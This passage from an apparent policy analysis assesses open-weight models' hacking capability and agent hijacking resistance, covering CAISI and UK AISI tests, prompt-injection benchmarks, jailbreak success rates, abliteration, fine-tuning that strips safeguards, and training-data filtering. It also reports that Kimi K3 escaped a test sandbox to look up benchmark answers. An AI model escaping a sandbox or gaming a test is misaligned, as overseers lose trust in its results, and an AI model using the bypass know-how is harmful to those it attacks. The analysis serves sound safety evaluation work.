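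Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest known attack got past the classifiers on Anthropic's models with little loss of ability, in tests on biology and other science questions. If similar attacks work for hacking, a highly skilled attacker can get a closed model to perform close to the level CAISI measured. The company that runs the model may still notice the activity and close the account. Axios points out that nobody can do this to a person running GLM-5.2 privately.

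The reachable ranking therefore differs from one attacker to another. In the notation used earlier, a capability test estimates C(a), but misuse also depends on S(a). A closed model can have a much higher C(a) than Kimi K3 and still be less useful to most attackers. The figures published in the Kimi K3 assessment don't show which attackers would find a closed model less useful, because the evaluators didn't repeat the hacking tests on the American models with their safeguards on.

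The results are also hard to interpret because the leading American models used for comparison are unnamed, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Their average ExploitBench score of 76% is well above the 57.2% that CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview earlier in the month, so they probably include newer models. Readers can't tell how many were publicly available. Two publicly available models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38.1% and 40.7% in the GLM-5.2 assessment. Kimi K3's 32% is only six to nine points lower, although small differences between the test set-ups make the exact gap uncertain.

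AISI gives a good reason to measure the capability gap anyway. The best closed models show defenders early what attackers may later be able to do with open weights. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. During that lag, companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws, but the gap doesn't mean that the open-weight model is safe today.

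The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it largely on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models, whose classifiers block advanced hacking requests. If so, safeguards on a closed model indirectly limited what an open-weight model learned. The evidence is thin, since it rests partly on an accusation by US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot copied from Anthropic's Fable in this way. A developer can also close such a gap quickly by having its model practise hacking directly, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

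GLM-5.3 sometimes produced complete attacks on V8 in Anthropic's tests, which also weakens the suggestion in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That suggestion rests partly on Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution. The Kimi K3 result was good evidence about one model in July, but open-weight models as a group had become more capable within weeks.

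### From scores to a risk level

Neither government assessment assigns a risk level or advises for or against releasing the weights. CAISI aimed to measure capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare models, but it didn't set a threshold for an unacceptable score. A developer or regulator who wants a rating has to choose that threshold and decide how the results affect the rating.

That step is difficult. Amazon's hacking threshold, for example, depends partly on whether a model can help someone discover new vulnerabilities. ExploitBench specifies which flaw to use, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could discover one. The network attack tests whether a model can carry out a long operation, but it begins after someone has broken in. Kimi K3 could do badly on full code execution and still substantially help the moderately skilled attacker Amazon has in mind.

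The rating would also depend on the baseline. Kimi K3 looks weak next to the leading American models, but it scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further through the network attack. An evaluator assessing marginal risk should use GLM-5.2 as the baseline, because people could already download it. That comparison shows a moderate increase in capability, of the kind that can lead to risk creep.

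Small differences between scores also need care. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench on 8 July, and the joint assessment reported 24% two weeks later, which The Decoder gives more exactly as 24.4%. Neither assessment explains the change. CAISI's figure has a standard error of 0.9 points, so if the later one is about as precise, chance could explain some of the difference but would not usually produce all of it. The evaluators may have changed the set-up slightly. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points in the joint assessment, and by nearly eleven if CAISI's earlier figure is used for GLM-5.2. The eight-point figure is the better choice because both scores come from the same assessment.

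UK AISI and CAISI show a wider margin of error for Kimi K3's overall hacking rating than for the other models' ratings because they estimated it from ExploitBench alone. For every other model, they had results from more kinds of hacking task. Using only ExploitBench would give too low a rating to a model that is unusually bad at browser exploits but good at, say, attacking websites.

Better evidence would have required access to the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, so other organisations could run the model on their own machines. An evaluator could then have given the full set of hacking tasks to the published model, to a copy without refusals and to a copy with further training on hacking. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights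 were public. By late November, AISI listed no such test on its blog, and Moonshot had published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

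## Agent hijacking tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI's misuse scores for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound because an attacker may be running the model and can remove its refusals. Agent hijacking instead harms the person running the model. A company whose agent sorts its email doesn't want that agent to be easier to trick, so any resistance the developer trained into the weights is normally still there during an attack. CAISI also tested how easily GLM-5.2 can be hijacked, about nine months after it reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than American ones.

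### When the operator is the victim

An agent receives its user's instructions and the emails, web pages and files it reads as a single stream of text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) traces hijacking to this lack of separation. An attacker only has to put a message where the agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction, which requires neither the weights nor an account.

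Refusing to continue is a poor defence against hijacking. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that the user's own task is still legitimate, so an agent that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious also fails its user. The agent should ignore the planted instruction and finish the task. This is a different skill from refusing to explain how to make a weapon, although the two overlap when the planted instruction is openly harmful.

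Open weights cause fewer problems for agent hijacking than for misuse, because the operator wants the protection. If Z.AI published a version of GLM-5.2 that was harder to hijack, honest companies would have good reason to switch to it. Operators can also add their own filters, and will leave them on, but they have to do that work themselves. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation running the model itself is responsible for access controls, logging and monitoring, and a small company might never set them up.

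### How CAISI tests for hijacking

For its January 2025 experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate user task with a malicious task planted in data the agent comes across. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI added more serious malicious tasks to the standard set, including running a program from an untrusted source, sending a user's files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet.

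The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then wrote attacks specifically for this model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others. The new attacks were developed in the office scenarios but also worked in the other three settings. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks written specifically for it.

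Repeated attempts also help the attacker. On five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. Even a 5% chance per attempt would give a 72% success rate after 25. So the cases that still failed were probably ones where the attack almost never works, and the average combines these with cases where it almost always works. CAISI recommends looking at each malicious task separately, partly because sending a harmless email to a stranger shouldn't count as much as stealing a user's largest files.

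### DeepSeek's models against American ones

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those running the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details.

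The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked, because 12 times a tiny rate can still be small. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one malicious task, and the table lists them with CAISI's main jailbreak result.

| Test | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to pass on two-factor login codes after an attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
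| Complied with openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |

Ticong also reports 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models under public jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fixed this since. *Security Stress Test* reports that 98% to 100% of attempts got past the safeguards of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The two rows of the table affect a risk rating differently. The difference in jailbreak resistance between R1-0528 and gpt-oss hardly matters to a criminal, who can remove the refusals from both open-weight models. The difference in hijacking resistance still matters to a company choosing between them, because the company will probably keep the safety training in place.

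CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to a White House request to study Chinese models, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation's finding about DeepSeek is fairly well supported, but its division between countries isn't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also had to leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

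Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. At least one attack succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, compared with 13 of 37 scenarios for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall attack success rate, at 8.5% of attempts, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 was at 4.8% and Opus 4.5 at 0.5%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the most resistant, and CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included no other American company's models. DeepSeek could have looked much less unusual in a comparison with Google's best model of the time.

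The competition also produced little evidence that greater capability alone makes a model harder to hijack. Across the 13 models, scores on difficult science questions correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

### GLM-5.2 in a simulated office

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its private test, HijackEval, in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI planted attacks in all three, using four malicious tasks. It recorded partial as well as full completion of the malicious task, which helps distinguish an agent that resisted from one that tried but failed to finish.

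CAISI collected 31 attacks from public sources. For each combination of model, malicious task and route, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and then measured that attack on a different set. This imitates an attacker who practices first, and it prevents lucky results during selection from inflating the measured success rate. If all 31 attacks really worked 10% of the time and an evaluator tried each on 20 scenarios, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one would succeed five or more times, giving a measured rate of at least 25%. On new scenarios, the same attack would succeed about 10% of the time.

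None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test. CAISI doesn't state how many scenarios the test covered, which matters because even zero successes in 100 independent tests would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Public attacks are also the easiest for a developer to train against.

CAISI therefore ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. In each of five runs, the search tried one candidate after another, and CAISI tracked the success rate of the best attack so far. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The search used only one malicious task and one route, so it is a much narrower test than the one with public attacks. It is closer, though, to what a determined attacker would do.

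An attacker could run the same kind of search on a private copy of GLM-5.2, for as long as they liked, before sending anything to a victim. Publishing the weights helps hijackers because practising on a closed model means sending attempts through the company's service, where staff may notice. But the practice may not help much against other models. In the competition, none of the sampled attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while those that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

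In its section on agent security, CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. Its executive summary makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better, comparing GLM-5.2 only with the Chinese open-weight models CAISI evaluated, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

As in the misuse tests, only the closed American models had system-level safeguards. It's therefore unclear how much of their lead comes from the models themselves and how much from protections that a company running GLM-5.2 could build for itself.

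### Defences the operator can add

*IterInject* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded against a DeepSeek agent in AgentDojo with no defence and with each of four optional defences, which gives an idea of what such protections can achieve.

| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.9% |
| Tool filter | Limits the agent to the tools its task needs, before it reads outside data | 0.4% |
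| Detector | Screens incoming data for planted instructions | 3.3% |
| Repetition | Repeats the user's request after data arrives | 12.7% |
| Delimiters | Mark where outside data begins and ends | 15.3% |

The tool filter works so well because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An agent with no email tool can't send a phishing email, even if an attacker has fooled it. The disadvantage is that nobody can predict which tools some jobs will need, because the agent finds out what to do only by reading the data.

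These rates are for standard attacks. Refining the attacks by trial and error raised the success rate against the undefended agent to 47.8%. Dziemian and colleagues also cite research in which adaptive attacks easily beat defences that standard attacks had reportedly never broken. They favour designs that restrict what an agent can do and stop outside data from controlling its actions. On that view, a company might be safer with an easily hijacked model that can only read documents than with a more resistant one that can also send email and run programs.

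### Fine-tuning, abliteration and resistance

Hijacking resistance is a lasting protection only if it survives the changes honest operators make to a model. Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data, and a security team might choose an abliterated copy because the original refuses some of the team's legitimate work.

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) has the largest reported loss of resistance to prompt injection. The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models on nearly 55,000 cybersecurity instructions and answers, and scored each model's resistance from 0 to 1 before and after the training. All seven scores fell, from an average of 0.88 to 0.27. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, dropping from 0.95 to 0.15, although its accuracy on security questions improved.

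However, the attacks came in the prompts given to the model, and no agent read outside data during a task, so this wasn't a test of agent hijacking. The training material deliberately included malware and phishing, so the malicious examples may have caused much of the damage. ElZemity and colleagues say their results can't confirm or rule this out. Six of the seven models also had fewer than ten billion parameters.

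Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models to be better at agent tasks, which is closer to what a company would do. The models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. The result concerns harmful requests in general and doesn't establish whether this training makes an agent easier for an outsider to redirect.

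Other fine-tuning makes models harder to hijack. According to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the extra training in Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model designed to resist planted instructions, cut the success rate of immediate attacks from 18.7% to zero. Attacks that stayed dormant until a later user message still worked 11.8% of the time. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) examined a more drastic approach, in which a model with no general training in following instructions is taught a single narrow task, and found a clear trade-off between security and the quality of the model's work. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have one predictable effect, and an operator has to test the version it will run.

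No published study appears to have given a model the same hijacking test before and after abliteration removed its refusals. The closest is *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026), which compared four open-weight models with uncensored or abliterated copies, running them as agents on 30 tasks that involved finding software flaws. The results were mixed. The less restricted copy of one Qwen model succeeded in 2.0% of runs, against 5.3% for the original, and the abliterated Llama couldn't use its tools properly. These results measure how well the agents did their assigned tasks, not whether an attacker could redirect them to other tasks.

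Abliteration could plausibly make an agent somewhat easier to hijack. An agent may ignore a planted instruction because it didn't come from the user, or because the requested action is plainly harmful, such as running malware. Abliteration would probably make the agent less likely to refuse to run malware, even if it could still tell that the instruction didn't come from the user. It might make little difference when the requested action looks harmless, such as marking an important email as read.

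*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that researchers have no reliable way to certify that a model's safety training survives local fine-tuning or quantisation, which compresses the weights to save memory. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that Z.AI seems to use for customers, and checked that the compression hadn't significantly reduced the model's performance on science and mathematics questions. Someone who compresses the model further to fit cheaper hardware can't assume that its resistance to hijacking will stay the same.

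### Hijacking scores and danger thresholds

Developers' thresholds for weapons and hacking concern how much a model could help a malicious user, whereas a hijacking score measures how easily an outsider can turn the model against an honest user. In the notation used earlier, the safeguards S(a) against an outsider who sends a malicious email include the model's resistance to hijacking and any defences the operator has added. Against a criminal who runs the model, S(a) includes neither, because the criminal already controls it. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public attacks, but this can't offset its compliance with requests to build browser exploits. Averaging the two results into a single security score would make the model look safer than it is.

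Marginal risk from hijacking should also be measured against a different baseline, the model the user would otherwise have run. A company that replaces Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V3.1 takes on extra risk even if dozens of equally vulnerable models are already on Hugging Face. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents comparative tests as a way to inform people about models they might adopt. That seems a better use for the scores than setting a minimum score for publishing weights, since an operator can choose another model or add defences.

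The harm can also reach people who didn't make that choice, such as someone who receives a phishing email from a hijacked agent. Small failure rates can add up, because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. If 1,000 of them were hostile and 0.5% of the attacks worked, there would be five hijackings. Real attackers usually know less about an agent than the competitors did, so their success rate should be lower. A stolen login code is also far less serious than what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

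Hijacking could matter more to a hacking threshold if the agent is a capable hacker. The simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed began with the attacker already inside the company's network. A company's own agent is often inside its network too, so an outsider who hijacked it might gain both access and the skill to use it. The agent would have to keep working for the outsider through a long series of steps, which is much harder to achieve than getting it to send a single phishing email. None of the harms CAISI reported in DeepSeek's agents went that far. A developer could test for this by planting attacks in the data of an agent that has hacking tools and access to a simulated network.

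## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data from training

A developer that can't rely on refusals can try to release a model that is less capable of the harm. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026, by removing hacking material from part of its training. It then compared the model with a build that had kept the material. On a test of writing exploits, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered build solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

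### What Moonshot removed

Developers usually train a large model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses general text. Many developers then add mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, often heavy in code and science, before reinforcement learning.

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

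Moonshot did not go back and filter the pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining carried over. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed the data from "the training corpus", which could make the removal sound more thorough than it was.

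Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argued that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that few people check. It may also have had a legal reason for caution. AsiaOne reports that a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

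### How much the removal achieved

The exploit test is Moonshot's own, and outsiders can't run it. The model, working as an agent, tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual protections switched on. It gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To solve a task, it has to run code of its choice on the target within three attempts.

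| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference from the percentages. All four match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which would be an odd coincidence if the test were a very different size. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could produce the same scores, but only if every count happened to be a multiple of two or three, respectively. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the data removed, which could easily be due to chance, but the released model's ten-task lead over Kimi K3 is unlikely to be.

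An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model with a success rate of p per attempt would solve 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks within three attempts. The released model's p would then be about 43% and the unfiltered build's about 54%, so the released model would need four or five attempts instead of three to match the unfiltered build's score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but someone running the model privately pays only for the computing time.

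Kimi K3's 33.3% on Moonshot's test isn't directly comparable to the 32% it scored on ExploitBench in the UK AISI / CAISI assessment, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and Moonshot's test counts only code execution. K3 achieved code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved it fully on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that it could take over a Chrome browser four times out of five.

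Cheating could also have inflated the scores. The flaws are public, so working attacks may be available online. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot ran its own test in a controlled environment, but outsiders can't check how well that environment isolated the agents.

### Why a capability rating would still rise

Comparing the two builds is a good way to check whether the removal worked, and few developers publish such a comparison. A capability rating, however, depends on how much the released model can do. If a framework set its threshold at 60% on this test, K3 would be well below it and K3.1 Pro well above it, with or without the hacking data.

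Moonshot's additional training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the hacking data lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. That fraction slightly understates the effect of the removal, because a model that already solves nearly every task has few points left to gain. On the ability scale that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, again assuming equally hard tasks, the removal reversed about a quarter of the gain.

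This casts some doubt on Moonshot's explanation of where the skill came from. If security content and security tasks had been the main sources, removing them should have reduced the skill more. Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of relevant material. Or general practice at coding and long tasks may teach most of what a model needs to write exploits, as Maier suggests. The second explanation would be a bigger problem for Moonshot, since it can't remove coding practice from the training of a model it sells for coding.

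Moonshot has a better case on marginal risk. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, beat the released K3.1 Pro on the test, but the unfiltered build would have beaten V4.1-Flash. Removing the hacking data may have kept Moonshot from setting a new high for open models, though the margin may have been only a single task.

Moonshot's own argument instead compares K3.1 Pro with closed models. Maier reports that, according to the company, closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking. This baseline rises with each better closed model, and it includes abilities that classifiers and account bans prevent many attackers from using.

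### Whether fine-tuning would restore the ability

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass. The refusals therefore offer little protection, and much of the model's risk depends on how durable the removal of hacking data is.

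No published test appears to have fine-tuned K3.1 Pro on hacking material to measure how much capability an attacker could regain. The unfiltered build gives a rough idea. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on suitable material might plausibly reach about 90.5%, and more specialised training might raise the score further. An evaluator estimating worst-case capability should start from 90.5% rather than 81.0%.

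The model's size is the main obstacle to retraining it for now. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Retraining a model generally takes more memory than running it, so only a well-funded attacker could afford the cluster of data-centre processors needed.

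### Filtering from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested far more thorough data removal with much smaller models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Sorting hundreds of millions of documents by hand is impossible, so they automated it:

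1. Software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. This caught 8.4% of the pretraining documents.
2. For the strictest version, the researchers deleted everything the software had flagged, in pretraining and in a shorter final phase.
3. For a milder version, they had a small AI classifier review the flagged documents in the final phase and put the harmless ones back.

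Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strict version also deleted a lot of harmless biology material, but the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers tested what the filtered models still knew with fairly harmless questions on topics such as virology. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on this harder version.

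O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were still resistant at the end, and had withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an honest company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from it. The safeguards that the researchers had added to other models after training quickly stopped working, although nobody was attacking them.

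However, the retraining attack took only 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $170 at $5 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more for little extra money.

They expect good training data to be harder to get. The dataset they used for the attack contains 24,453 documents, and its makers spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. Genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. But that protection could disappear suddenly, because one person can compile a dataset and share it publicly.

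### Information supplied to the model

A model can still answer questions about a subject filtered out of its training data if it is given a relevant document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave filtered models the relevant abstract with each one. The models answered well. An agent that can search the web could find such documents on its own.

Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped. This training scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, and models that had it were bad at using dangerous information even when it was given to them. But every defence tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together, failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

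This may matter less when the information is easy to find. The researchers point out that an attacker who can give the model a document can also read it. The model helps more if the attacker has the right papers but doesn't understand them.

The limit is more serious for hacking. An agent that attacks a program usually has access to it, and Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint. Much of the work is reading unfamiliar code and trying things out, so a model that was never trained on a description of a particular flaw may still be able to exploit it.

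### From biology to hacking

Moonshot's removal differed from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment in almost every respect.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biology related to weapons | Hacking |
| Stages filtered | All of them | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Score after removal | About chance on the harder test | 81.0% |
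| Attempts to retrain the ability | Up to 305 million tokens | None published |

Moonshot filtered its data late in training, which could explain much of the gap. How thoroughly the data is filtered probably matters too, since OpenAI saw little effect when it roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss.

The subject being filtered may matter just as much. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Hacking draws on precise facts about particular systems, which a filter can target, but also on programming skill and persistence, which are useful for nearly everything a coding agent does. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, citing offensive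 hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example.

The difference in size is less concerning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models of widely varying sizes. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents to keep more of the harmless material. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as models trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

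*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that work with proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data reduced performance on virus-related tasks, more so in larger models. But a single run of adversarial fine-tuning cost only about $50, and the excluded proteins are publicly available. Filtering can therefore work better on a larger model and still be affordable to attack, especially if the missing data is public.

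### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can train a model to resist later changes instead of withholding knowledge from it. In one common approach, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make little progress. Other methods are meant to make the model lose its general abilities if someone tries to retrain it for harm. If these methods worked, a published model could keep its safeguards without anyone guarding it.

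So far, tamper-resistant training has not worked for long. The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that attackers could undo existing methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that current safeguards make models safer as released but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. Tamper-resistant training applied to a finished model therefore has much the same weakness as refusal training.

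Starting earlier seems to help here too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they added steps that trained the model to be worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did. For a model with a billion parameters, this took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

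That is a large improvement, but it was shown on a small model and a harmless subject. Nobody knows whether it would hold for a model thousands of times larger, or for a skill like hacking. Casper and colleagues argue that with enough data and training, people can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. So the useful measure of a safeguard's durability is how much data and training an attacker needs to defeat it.

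### When a safeguard may count

For published weights, the value of a safeguard against an attacker with a budget of *b* is

D(b) = C₀(b) − C₁(b)

where C₀(b) is the most capability the attacker could get from an unprotected version of the model, and C₁(b) is the most they could get from the protected one. A rating should credit the safeguard only with the difference that remains at the budget of the attackers it is meant to cover.

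Refusal training does badly on this measure. D is large for an attacker who spends nothing, but Anthropic removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. *Deep Ignorance* reports that a substantial difference remained after an attacker who already had the data spent about $170 on computing. For K3.1 Pro, D is 9.5 points at a budget of zero, and no figure has been published for higher budgets.

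The most important choice is the adversary, which should be the most capable attacker the rating is meant to cover, because one person can retrain a model and upload the result for everyone else. Testers should try several kinds of attack, including fine-tuning, abliteration and supplying the missing information, both separately and in combination. Testing only fine-tuning on the *Deep Ignorance* models would have missed the combination of attacks that defeated every defence.

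Testers should report the costs of computing, data and expertise separately, because these can fall at different rates. A shared dataset, for example, could suddenly remove most of the cost of an attack. Testers should also compare the total with the cost of using another model. If retraining K3.1 Pro cost $100,000, an attacker might download V4.1-Flash instead. The safeguard would still reduce the risk added by K3.1 Pro, but it would do little to reduce the overall risk.

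A developer that wants to publish has a reason to stop attacking its own safeguard too early, so outside testers should have the weights before release, when their results can still change the decision. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. A developer's own results deserve more trust if others can repeat them. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, so anyone can try a stronger attack on the models.

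K3.1 Pro doesn't yet meet these conditions. Moonshot measured its filter's effect on a private exploit test, and no outsider has published an attempt to reverse the filtering. Until someone does, a rating of the published weights should not count the removal as a safeguard and should assume that an attacker can get the model to score at least 90.5% on that test. An outside team with enough hardware could replace that assumption with a measurement by fine-tuning the model on security material and running the test before and after, if Moonshot gave it access.

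## The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework for open-weight models

After estimating what an attacker could get from its weights, a developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The frameworks from OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind are of limited help because those companies wrote them mainly for models they serve themselves. In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework specifically for released weights.

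Tse and colleagues wrote the framework as a companion to a general one that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had issued in July. They looked for steps in the general framework that work only while the developer controls the model, such as checking users' identities, and proposed substitutes. The new framework applies only to open-weight models that are near the frontier in a dangerous field. It advises developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to following it.

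The limits come from the general framework. Its "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and its "yellow lines" are early signs that a developer needs stronger protections. Tse and colleagues consider how much extra margin a developer should leave when it plans to publish the weights.

### The four dimensions

The framework sets that margin by weighing four dimensions. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first three were already in the 2025 version of the general framework.

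- Deployment environment is where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight. Once the weights are public, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer that nobody monitors.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including malicious users, careless operators and the model itself.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, meaning those an attacker's plan would fail without.
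- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because its software is secure or its DNA suppliers screen their orders.

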